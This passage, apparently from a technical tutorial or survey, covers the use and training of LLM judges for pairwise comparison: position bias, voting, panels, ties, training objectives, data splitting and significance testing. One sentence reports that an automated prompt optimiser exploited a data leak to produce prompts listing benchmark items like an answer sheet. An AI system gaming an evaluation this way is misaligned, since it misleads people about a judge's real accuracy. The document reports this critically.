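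A judge's position bias can change direction from pair to pair, so measuring its average and subtracting that from every verdict may not correct individual verdicts, although it would take less computation. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, tested one judge that favoured the first output on 30% of pairs in a data set and the second on 33%. Its average bias was close to zero, yet it was consistent on only 37% of pairs.

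### Combining the cheap remedies

Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges: a plain prompt, swapping the order of the outputs, a rubric, reasoning, a reference answer, two kinds of repeated or multi-model voting, and two combinations. The main results cover five of these strategies. The "combined" strategy asks for reasoning and rubric scores in one prompt and runs it with the outputs in both orders.

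The judges evaluated 400 human-labeled pairs from MT-Bench and 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the label.

| Benchmark | Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
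| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| MT-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| LLMBar | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| LLMBar | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
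| LLMBar | GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| LLMBar | Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| LLMBar | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Swapping raised every judge's score on MT-Bench, though the gains were often small enough to be due to chance, and lowered every score on LLMBar. Much of this is due to the scoring rule, since Soumik counted every disagreement as a tie and gave credit only for an exact match with the label. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels are ties, but four of the five judges called a tie on only 3–4% of pairs with the plain prompt, so the extra ties from swapping could match some labels.

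Every pair in LLMBar has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. When a judge's verdict flips with the order of the outputs, a single verdict is right about half the time. A judge whose flips are counted as ties should therefore lose about half a point for each percent of pairs that flip, and GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would correspond to flips on about 22% of pairs. These results are evidence only against treating disagreement as a tie, and a developer who averaged probabilities over both orders would avoid that loss. Soumik, however, advises against swapping at all on data of this kind.

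Reasoning was the safest single change. It never lowered a score, and it raised Claude's LLMBar score by 13 points. It also weakened the preference for markdown, which swapping barely affected, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But with reasoning, GPT-4o went from no clear preference on length (−0.04) to favouring padded answers (+0.26). The general-purpose rubric did little to help and lowered Llama's LLMBar score by 8 points, so the wording of a rubric probably matters more than having one.

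Soumik suggests that the combined prompt works well because it makes verdicts more consistent across the two orders, leaving fewer ties. The counts support this only for Claude, whose ties fell from 33% with swapping alone to 12%. For the other four judges, ties stayed level or rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined prompt still achieved the highest agreement on MT-Bench, at about \$0.001 per comparison, compared with about \$0.015 for Claude using the same strategy.

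### Repeating the comparison

Repeats reduce random variation, but if they all show the outputs in the same order, they also make a position preference look more certain. In the example, when the better output always comes second, each vote is right 27% of the time and a majority of 11 votes is right only 5% of the time. When the better output always comes first, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. Average accuracy over the two cases is 52%, lower than the 57.5% from a single vote.

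The remedy is to split the votes evenly between the two orders. With 36 votes in each order, the expected number of correct votes is $36 \times 0.881 + 36 \times 0.269 \approx 41.4$, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The expected number is 1.6 standard deviations above the 36 needed for a draw, so the majority is correct about 95% of the time. The next table compares the options for this pair, with ties broken by a coin flip.

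| Method | Calls | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One vote in a random order | 1 | 57.5% |
| Majority of 11 votes, all in one randomly chosen order | 11 | 52% |
| Repeat both orders until one output leads | About 6 on average | 73% |
| Majority of 24 votes, 12 in each order | 24 | 82% |
| Majority of 72 votes, 36 in each order | 72 | 95% |
| Average the probabilities over both orders | 2 | 100% |

The last row is 100% only because the example assumes that the judge perceives a small difference in the right direction. If it perceived one in the wrong direction, averaging would always pick the worse output, and more votes would bring the error rate closer to 100%.

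Real judges usually need fewer repeats, because most pairs are easier than this one. Yagubyan measured how often a smaller number of runs gave the same majority verdict as all 50. Averaged over easy and hard questions, a single run did so 86.6% of the time, about 3 runs reached 90%, and 11 runs reached 95%. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The paper's abstract gives 15 as the number for hard questions in the same sentence as the 95% target, which makes those questions seem to need far fewer runs than they did.

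The 50-run verdict is the judge's own most common answer, which may be wrong, so 11 runs can reproduce a mistaken verdict as reliably as a correct one. Because the order of the outputs varied between runs, the repeats reduced position effects as well as chance variation.

To save calls, Vardasbi and colleagues ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and repeat this only while the outputs are tied, up to 24 calls in total. Across three judges and two kinds of task, this method matched the accuracy of making 24 calls for every pair while using 81% fewer, or about 4.6 per pair.

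The method works because, for nearly every pair in the study, the judge's verdict never varied in at least one of the two orders. Suppose a judge always picks output X when X comes first, because its position bias and its preference agree. When X comes second, the judge usually picks Y but occasionally picks X. Once it picks X in that order, X takes the lead, and further runs can't reverse it. Over 12 repeats, the verdict varied in both orders for only 0.7–6.3% of pairs, depending on the judge and data set.

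In the illustrative pair, neither order is that stable, so stopping early gives 73% accuracy instead of the 82% from 24 votes. Vardasbi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds of a one-token verdict by ten. At that temperature, the judge in the example would almost always pick whichever output came first, and the 24 votes would end in a tie. Repeated calls can recover a small preference only if the temperature is high enough for the verdict to vary.

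A second version of the method asks the judge how confident it is and stops early on pairs that seem likely to stay tied. It needed only about 3 calls per pair and was slightly less accurate. Stated confidence may help predict whether a judge will repeat its verdict, but it is less useful for detecting mistakes. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect pairwise verdicts.

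### Panels and debate

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that a vote among several different judges helped only slightly on answers of similar quality, although a majority would quickly become more accurate than any single judge if their errors were independent. When the two answers were swapped, a panel of three strong judges changed its verdict on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member alone. For three weaker judges, the rate fell from 41.5% to 40.0%.

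Debate, in which several copies of one model take on different roles and discuss the answers, mostly made verdicts less consistent. For Qwen3-4B, the rate of changed verdicts rose from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard version of the test. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 64.9% to 51.8%, but its rate in the paper's main results was 41.3%, so the apparent improvement may come from an unusually poor baseline.

Panels disappoint because judges tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

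$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. That makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges for estimating an average error rate, though the formula doesn't predict how accurate their majority will be.

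Stronger judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of RewardBench pairs on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, below the three judges' average of 71%.

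Adding weaker judges made the panel's errors more varied but didn't always improve its verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. It scored 71.3% on the safety comparisons, beating the three frontier judges, but did slightly worse than them on RewardBench, with 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues also tried giving less weight to agreement among judges with similar errors, but neither of their two specialised rules beat a plain majority vote on eight factuality data sets.

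Two studies of labelling tasks found even more overlap between judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. The panel in *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 models and prompts and was worth about 2.6 independent judges, though it was more accurate than any single member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar family effect in one of their data sets but not in RewardBench.

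Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two systems. Ten judges who each vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes are not independent. In simulated tests of this size by Hossain and colleagues, treating them as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, against 52% when each pair counted once. A developer should calculate the margin of error from the number of pairs rather than the number of votes.

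### Whether to allow ties

A tie option is easy to add and lets a judge return a verdict of no meaningful difference. Human voters use ties this way. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, but 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were close. Dropping ties makes the gap between two models look larger than it is. If one model wins 45 votes, the other wins 35 and 20 are ties, the first has 56% of the decisive votes but 55% when each tie counts as half a win.

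Language model judges can also call ties when there is a real difference, especially if the prompt warns them against superficial features. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested this with 100 pairs of answers that all reached the correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer supported the conclusion fully, while the other left out a step and displayed citations. Two annotators both preferred the fuller answer in 91 pairs.

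Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash from rewarding weaker answers that had citations. But the instructions also led the judges to call ties on pairs where the annotators saw a clear winner. A test that used only identical answers and obvious errors would not have revealed this problem, because accuracy stayed at 93% or higher when one answer was simply wrong.

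A two-step method avoided most of this loss. The first call rewrote both answers to remove the citation formatting while keeping the conclusion and the supporting steps, and the second compared the rewritten versions. The judges then picked the fuller answer in 96.5–100% of cases. The method might do worse on unanticipated faults, because the rewriting prompt listed the kinds of difference to preserve and the researchers had built the pairs around those same kinds.

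Forcing the judge to choose preserves more information about its preference than allowing ties, provided that the developer uses both orders of the outputs. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with two options, three options including a tie, and five levels of preference. After averaging the probabilities over both orders, Llama 3.1 8B was right on RewardBench 74.2% of the time with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. The two-option prompt also had the smallest squared error, so its probabilities conveyed uncertainty better than an explicit tie did. An averaged probability of 52% is effectively a tie, but it still shows which output the judge slightly prefers.

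Landesberg tested GPT-5 on pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference labels had a winner. In direct comparison, the model chose a side 97.9% of the time, even though it could have called a tie. Most of those choices were right, so a prompt that pushed it towards ties would have discarded useful verdicts. Best-of-n selection has to pick an output, so it benefits from forced choices averaged over both orders. An audit like the résumé test is meant to detect whether any difference exists, so allowing ties is better there.

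## Training a judge on labelled pairs

Averaging a judge's verdicts won't help if the judge detects no difference between two outputs or prefers the worse one. Training might, because it changes what the judge detects. The developer collects pairs with a known winner, adjusts the model's weights so that its verdicts fit the labels, and then tests it on pairs not used in training.

### Collecting the pairs

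The training pairs should be about as close as the ones the judge will meet in use. If one output in every training pair is fluent and the other is garbled, a judge can fit the labels by checking fluency alone, and it will learn nothing about spotting 8 g of paracetamol where a leaflet should say 4 g. The labels also have to be right often enough to learn from, and each source of labels has its own weakness:

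| Source | Where the label comes from | Main risk in training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The developer damages one output | The judge learns the habits of whatever planted the errors |
| Checkable answers | An answer key | The pairs cover only questions that have a key |
| Human votes | Annotators choose | Annotators disagree, or share a taste for length or formatting |
| Behavioural records | People click, buy or ignore | Small differences may be chance |

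Planting errors makes labelled pairs easy to produce. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 17,000 pairs, a model altered a real user's request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original request. Pairs like these teach a judge to check whether an answer fits the request, but they give it less practice at finding a wrong fact. The other 5,000 pairs used mathematics problems, with a sampled wrong solution as the worse output.

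Labelling pairs by checking answers limits the difficulty of the questions that can be used, because each pair needs one right and one wrong response. Singh and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question from each model, and between 34% and 79% of the questions had both right and wrong responses, depending on the model and the data set. This excluded many hard questions for weak models, which got every response wrong, and many easy questions for strong models, which got every response right. They also never trained a judge on responses from the model it was built on, to keep any bias towards its own writing out of the results. A developer who wants a judge for best-of-n selection from that same model might reasonably train it on that model's responses.

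People disagree even on ordinary pairs. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports that the highest agreement among people on MT-Bench is 82%. Human votes can also measure the wrong thing. In *LOLA* (2024), a study of how to choose headlines, survey respondents who tried to pick the headline that got more clicks did not do significantly better than guessing.

The headlines in that study came from Upworthy, a US news site that showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same article. The site's public archive holds 32,487 such tests from 2013 to 2015. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) analyses a subset of 3,603 tests with two variants each, in which the median variant had 3,178 impressions. About 1% of the people who see a typical headline in the archive click on it, which would give the median variant roughly 32 clicks. The other headline would need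 a click rate of about 1.6% for the difference to be statistically significant, so many recorded winners may have won by chance.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested judges only on the clearest pair from each experiment, and only if the difference was significant. About a third of the experiments in their test period had no such pair. The remaining labels are much more reliable, but the selection removes many of the pairs closest in quality, so a judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs will overstate its accuracy on close ones. Some labels will still be due to chance, since among four equally good headlines, at least one pair would appear "significant" about a fifth of the time.

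*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company report on predicting which version of a web page will win a test, shows what can happen without that filter. The labels came from a marketing agency's library of past tests. When Dooskin recalculated the statistics, 44% of the named winners came from tests with no significant difference. The untrained judge agreed slightly more with the full set of labels (a kappa of 0.14) than with the significant ones alone (0.11). The difference is well within the margin of error, but we would expect one in this direction if the agency's staff and the model shared the same beliefs about good design.

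Random errors in the labels mostly increase the number of pairs the developer needs. If 70% of the labels are right, a real pattern appears in them at only 40% of its strength, by the $2\ell - 1$ formula given earlier. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that strength, so the developer needs roughly six times as many pairs as with perfect labels. Systematic errors are worse, because the judge learns them as if they were real patterns, and more data with the same errors reinforces them.

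A stronger model can also supply the labels. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 score and explain 100,000 pairs for about \$4,000. Their largest judge agreed with GPT-4 on about 90% of test pairs, which they present as better than the 82% agreement among people. The comparison is misleading, because a judge that copied all of GPT-4's labels, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reused these records but selected harder ones, which raised the share of pairs it classes as hard from 6% to 17%. It derived difficulty from the scores attached to the two answers. The teacher's choice of winner is probably least reliable when those scores are close, so a developer who selects close pairs this way should check a sample by hand.

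### Choosing an objective

An objective, or loss, is a number that measures how badly the judge's verdicts fit the labels. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. The simplest loss for a judge that prints A or B is

$$-\ln p(\text{correct verdict}).$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is 0.51 if the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 60%. The loss falls to 0.11 at 90% and rises to 2.30 at 10%.

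Training a judge to explain its verdict before giving it requires example explanations. Singh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each training pair several times and used the judgments that ended in the correct verdict. The loss covers every token of these judgments. The verdict may be only one token out of 300, so the judge mostly learns to write like GPT-4o. Some of the explanations will also be bad, because faulty reasoning still leads to the correct verdict half the time by chance.

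The second objective is the pairwise logistic loss given earlier for reward models, which score each output alone. With the earlier scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(2.1 - 1.4) = 0.40$. Widening the gap between the scores to 2 reduces the loss to 0.13. The order of the outputs can't affect their scores, but a small difference may be harder to detect because the model never processes the two outputs together.

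Both of these losses treat a narrow win like a wide one. When the data record how often people chose each output, the developer can train the judge to match those shares instead:

$$\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the observed share for output $i$ and $p_i$ is the judge's probability for it. Suppose one headline has a click rate of 1.2% and the other 0.8%, so that the shares are 60% and 40%. A judge that gives the winner 90% has a loss of 0.31, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of only 0.02. The verdict loss would rank these two judges the other way round, at 0.11 and 0.69. Matching shares therefore suits close-quality pairs, where near-certainty would be a mistake.

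The shares don't show how much data they are based on, since 6 clicks against 4 give the same shares as 600 against 400. Jung and An also tried fitting the counts directly. Their model predicts a headline's click rate as $\sigma(\alpha + s)$, where $s$ is the headline's score and $\alpha$ is the appeal of the article, which all its headlines share. The loss measures how improbable the recorded clicks are at those rates, so headlines with more impressions carry more weight.

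Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two judgments of the same pair. One, $y^+$, is good, for example because it reaches the right verdict, and the other, $y^-$, is bad. The loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the judge now writes that judgment, $\pi_0$ is the probability before DPO began, and $\beta$ is a constant, which Singh and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good judgment by 4 and lowers that of the bad one by 6, the difference is 10, the bracket times $\beta$ is 1, and the loss is 0.31.

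The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two judgments' log-probabilities. It would also be 0.31 if both judgments had become less likely, with the good one's log-probability down by 2 and the bad one's down by 12. One of the recipes that Singh and colleagues tested adds the supervised loss to DPO. The supervised loss falls as the good judgment becomes more likely, regardless of what happens to the bad one.

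Reinforcement learning needs no example judgments, just the pair and its label. The judge writes several judgments of its own, and in *J1* each earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues use GRPO, described earlier, which turns each reward $r_j$ into an advantage,

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight judgments are right, the right ones each have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the pair has no effect on training at that stage, however good its label is.

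Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a reward of −1 for wrong verdicts. In the standard form of GRPO this shouldn't matter, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. Their scores still changed by as much as six points on a benchmark of 205 pairs, which suggests that two training runs can differ that much by chance.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), describes DPO as stable and light on compute but limited by its fixed set of examples, which can't adapt as the model changes. Reinforcement learning uses more compute, but its examples change with the model because the judge keeps producing new judgments.

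For short texts with click data, the choice between the better objectives seems to matter little. Jung and An trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several ways. Fitting counts was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than matching shares, with an interval from −0.2 to +2.0. On all 38,931 pairs of headlines from the same test, including the unclear ones, the advantage was similar and the interval excluded zero, but they ran that analysis after seeing the main result. Replacing the counts with a plain record of wins and losses lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, so the size of a win was informative.

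### Keeping order out of the labels

Suppose that the better output comes first in 82% of the training pairs. On a pair where the judge perceives no difference, the verdict loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 82%, which is log-odds of 1.5. Training has then produced exactly the position term of the biased judge in the earlier examples. In general, if the better output comes first in a share $f$ of the pairs, the labels teach a position term of

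$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Imbalances of this size occur in practice. In the library that Dooskin used, the new version of a page beat the original in 257 of 337 tests. A developer who trained a judge on these pairs and always showed the original first would teach it to favour the second position by about 1.2 in log-odds.

Shuffling the order of the outputs balances the labels on average, but a small subset can stay unbalanced. If the better output came first in most of the medical pairs, the judge could learn to favour the first position on medical questions. Swap augmentation removes this imbalance by including every pair in both orders. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *JudgeLM* for judges that score two answers and then explain the scores. They swapped the two answers, then swapped the scores and the references to "answer 1" and "answer 2" in GPT-4's judgment to match.

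Training on both orders pushes the position term towards zero, because removing the term lowers the total loss. The biased judge in the earlier example gives the correct letter a probability of 88% in one order and 27% in the other, for losses of 0.13 and 1.31. Without the position term, it would give 62% in both orders, for a loss of 0.47 each time, and the total would fall from 1.44 to 0.95.

Adding a swapped copy of each pair also neutralises the teacher's position bias. If GPT-4 picked an answer only because it came first, the same answer wins from second place in the swapped copy. The label may still be wrong, but the two copies together favour neither position.

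Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a judge with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training pairs:

| Training | Same verdict after a swap | Favours first | Favours second | Agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 pairs | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% | 75.9% |
| 3,500 pairs with swap augmentation | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% | 76.5% |
| 10,000 pairs, no augmentation | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 78.9% |

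Swapping the order of answers in the training pairs improved position consistency about as much as nearly tripling the number of pairs did. But it raised agreement with GPT-4 by less than a point, while the extra pairs raised it by three. A swapped copy contains no new evidence about what makes an answer good. The judge still favoured the first position far more often than the second, so it makes sense to average over both orders when using the judge, too. Jung and An do this with their pairwise judge even though they trained it on both orders.

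*J1* rewards a judge only when it is right in both orders. The table shows results for three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on the pairs of right and wrong answers that Frick and colleagues collected. The last two columns follow from the accuracies that Whitehouse and colleagues report for each order.

| Training | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
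| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
| Both orders | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

The stricter reward made the judge much more consistent across the two orders but no more accurate. Compared with training on both orders alone, the share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it got right in neither rose by 5.8. Accuracy in a single order stayed between 58% and 59% for all three versions. This may be because the reward favours any stable habit. By the baselines given earlier, coin flips would earn it on a quarter of pairs, and always picking the longer output would earn it on half. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, the three versions scored 36.6%, 42.0% and 45.4% in consistent accuracy, so both changes may have helped there, though the margin of error is about five points.

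Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each response separately from 0 to 10 and is rewarded in training when the better response gets the higher score. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs from Frick and colleagues correctly and tied on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues compare the 53.8% with the pairwise judges' consistent accuracy and conclude that the pointwise judge is better. But breaking its ties at random would raise its accuracy to 58.5%, the same as the pairwise judges' accuracy in a single order. Its advantage on this test is that its verdict doesn't depend on the order of the responses, and scoring both responses takes no more compute than judging the pair in both orders.

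*FairJudge* combines three of the objectives in sequence. Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them as follows:

1. Supervised training on judgments that include a rubric, the reasoning and a verdict. This teaches the format and the use of criteria.
2. DPO on judgments of the same pair after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different order, length or layout. The good judgment ignores the change and the bad one follows it.
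3. Reinforcement learning on both pairwise verdicts and pointwise scores. A correct pairwise verdict earns 2 points. A score earns 2 minus its distance from the reference score, so 7 where the reference is 8 earns 1 point.

The formula for the third stage compares the judge's verdicts and scores each with the same reference scores, never with each other. Any agreement between the two kinds of judging therefore comes from fitting the same labels, although the paper presents this stage as a reward for that agreement.

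Leaving out any one of the three stages lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels by 1.1 to 2.8 points on one test set. On the paper's own benchmark of about 1,000 items, agreement with the labels fell by 2.7 to 3.4 points. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the results support using all three stages but are too imprecise to rank them.

### Splitting the data and choosing baselines

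A judge can score well on test pairs by memorizing training pairs. If headline X beat headline Y in training, and a test pair contains X and Z from the same article, the judge can pick X without comparing it to Z. Splitting the pairs at random allows this, and can also put a pair in the training set and its swapped copy in the test set. Splitting by question, article or other source item before making any pairs prevents both problems.

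Singh and colleagues used two test sets, one with new responses to training questions and one with new questions. Nearly all their judges did worse on the new questions, so a test that reuses training questions overstates how well a judge will do on new ones. Jung and An kept all the data from each experiment in the same split. They also split by date, training on experiments from before October 2014 and testing on later ones. A split by date resembles real use, where a judge trained on past data must judge new material.

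Public data may already have leaked to the model through its original training. Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a model could recognise winners from memory. Jung and An gave their base model the first half of each of 600 headlines and asked it to complete them. It completed one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. This check would miss a memory too weak to reproduce a headline's wording.

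The developer also needs a third set of pairs for choosing settings. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their final models by accuracy on RewardBench, so their RewardBench score is probably a little high. Their scores on other benchmarks don't have this problem. Prompts can also overfit. Dooskin's team had a program rewrite the judge's prompt to improve the judge's results, and because of a leak in the data, the program produced prompts that listed benchmark items by their identifiers, like an answer sheet.

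A trained judge should beat very simple rules, such as always picking the new version of the page. In Dooskin's data, that rule would be right about 76% of the time. On 33 tests where the untrained judge's votes were unanimous, the judge was right 75.8% of the time and the rule was right 93.9% of the time.

A simple text classifier is a stronger baseline. Jung and An built one from counts of words and two-word phrases, with more weight on rare ones, and another from sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both use logistic regression on the training pairs to predict the winner. They take little computing power, and swapping the two outputs reverses the sign of the score without changing its size. If a fine-tuned judge can't beat such a classifier, it has probably learned only which words and topics tend to win. On pairs that differ by one wrong digit, a classifier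 based on word counts should do little better than chance, so a higher score would suggest that the planted errors left obvious traces.

The comparison should also include the untrained model, with the same prompt and the same pairs, each shown in both orders. Without it, the developer can't separate the effect of training from the ability the model already had. The same controls for position bias apply to both judges.

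### How many test pairs

A judge that is right on a share $p$ of $n$ test pairs has a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 3.7 points either way with 600 pairs and 1.7 points with 2,892. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so if ten pairs share each question, the number of questions is a safer measure of sample size than the number of pairs.

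Comparing two judges on the same pairs gives a more precise result than two separate margins suggest. Suppose that on 600 pairs an untrained judge is right on 420 (70%) and a trained one on 444 (74%). If each judge had seen different pairs, the difference of 4 points would have a margin of 5.1, and the gain could easily be chance. But on the same pairs, the ones that both judges get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Suppose they differ on 60 pairs, with the trained judge right on 42 and the untrained one on 18. McNemar's test asks how likely so uneven a split would be if each of those pairs were equally likely to favour either judge:

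$$z = \frac{42 - 18}{\sqrt{42 + 18}} = 3.1.$$

A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, and 3.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2%. If the judges had differed on 200 pairs, split 112 to 88, the gain would still be 4 points but $z$ would be only 1.7. Pairing therefore helps most when the two judges make many of the same mistakes, as an untrained model and its fine-tuned version often do.

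A paired bootstrap also tests whether the two judges differ, and it gives an interval for the difference. The developer draws 600 pairs at random from the 600, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the judges on that draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If several pairs share a question, the developer should draw questions instead, including all of a question's pairs each time it is drawn.

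Jung and An used this method to compare an off-the-shelf judge, Claude Opus 5.5, with their embedding classifier. On 600 pairs the judge was 3.2 points behind, with an interval from −7.8 to +1.7, so either could have been better. On all 2,892 pairs it was 2.6 points behind, with an interval from −4.7 to −0.5, which was enough to show that the classifier was better. They calculate that 600 pairs would reliably reveal a difference between two trained judges only if it exceeded 3.7 to 5.4 points, depending on the judges, so a developer hoping for a two-point gain needs thousands of pairs.

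None of these tests accounts for random variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) applies both McNemar's test and a paired bootstrap to two fine-tuned classifiers and finds no significant difference on either of two data sets. But on one data set, only one of four training runs worked for the first classifier, while all four worked for the second. The tests used a single successful run of each, so they could not reflect this difference. Repeating the training with different random seeds reveals such variation. When Jung and An trained their count-based model three times, its average lead over the share-based one shrank from 0.9 points to 0.4.

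## How much training raises accuracy

Training on labelled pairs can raise a judge's accuracy a great deal. In the headline study, Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which of two headlines it would click. It picked the one that got more clicks in 53.7% of 2,892 held-out pairs. Fine-tuning on click records raised its accuracy to 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger general-purpose model, reached 72.1% without this training.

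### Picking the headline that gets more clicks

Both headlines in a pair introduced the same article, with the same image and lead paragraph, so they resemble two samples from one model for the same prompt. But people wrote them, and they often share few words. Upworthy showed the headlines to random groups of readers. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. The untrained model and Opus both picked the Batman headline.

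Jung and An also kept only pairs whose click rates clearly differed. These pairs are not near-duplicates, and if quality means clicks, they are not close in quality either. They are hard because an untrained judge can barely detect the difference. The results are therefore good evidence about how much training can help a judge with a small $d$, but weak evidence about texts that differ by one word.

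The table gives accuracy on all 2,892 pairs, with margins of error between one and two points.

| Judge | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | Nothing | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline got more clicks | Nothing | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Nothing | 62.8% |
| Word-count classifier | Training pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ten solved examples in the prompt | 71.2% |
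| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 72.1% |
| Embedding classifier | Training pairs | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | Click records | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Click records | 86.5% |

The 53.7% baseline makes the gain from training look slightly too large. It comes from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the model was asked which output it preferred. Asking about click rates instead raised accuracy to 57.0%. A compressed copy of the instruction-tuned version reached 59.2% on a subset of 2,292 pairs. Measured from these higher baselines, training adds 27 to 30 points rather than 33, which is still a large gain.

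Training affected accuracy much more than model size did. The smallest fine-tuned model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat Opus by 11 points, and going from 4 to 8 billion parameters made no clear difference. Training the 8B model took only 43 minutes on one Apple M5 Max.

Neither more compute nor examples in the prompt closed the gap for the untrained judges. Opus with high reasoning effort and five votes per pair reached 73.7% on 600 of the pairs, level with the embedding classifier. For Sonnet, Jung and An found the ten training pairs most similar to each test pair and put them in the prompt along with their winners. This raised accuracy by 8.5 points, but Sonnet was still 15 points less accurate than the fine-tuned 8B model.

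Fine-tuning raised accuracy less when there were fewer labels. With a random quarter of the training data, the fine-tuned model scored 77.8%, only about four points above the 73.6% scored by the embedding classifier, which takes almost no computing power. The fine-tuned model's score rose to 84.5% with half the data, while the classifier's rose only to 74.7% with all of it.

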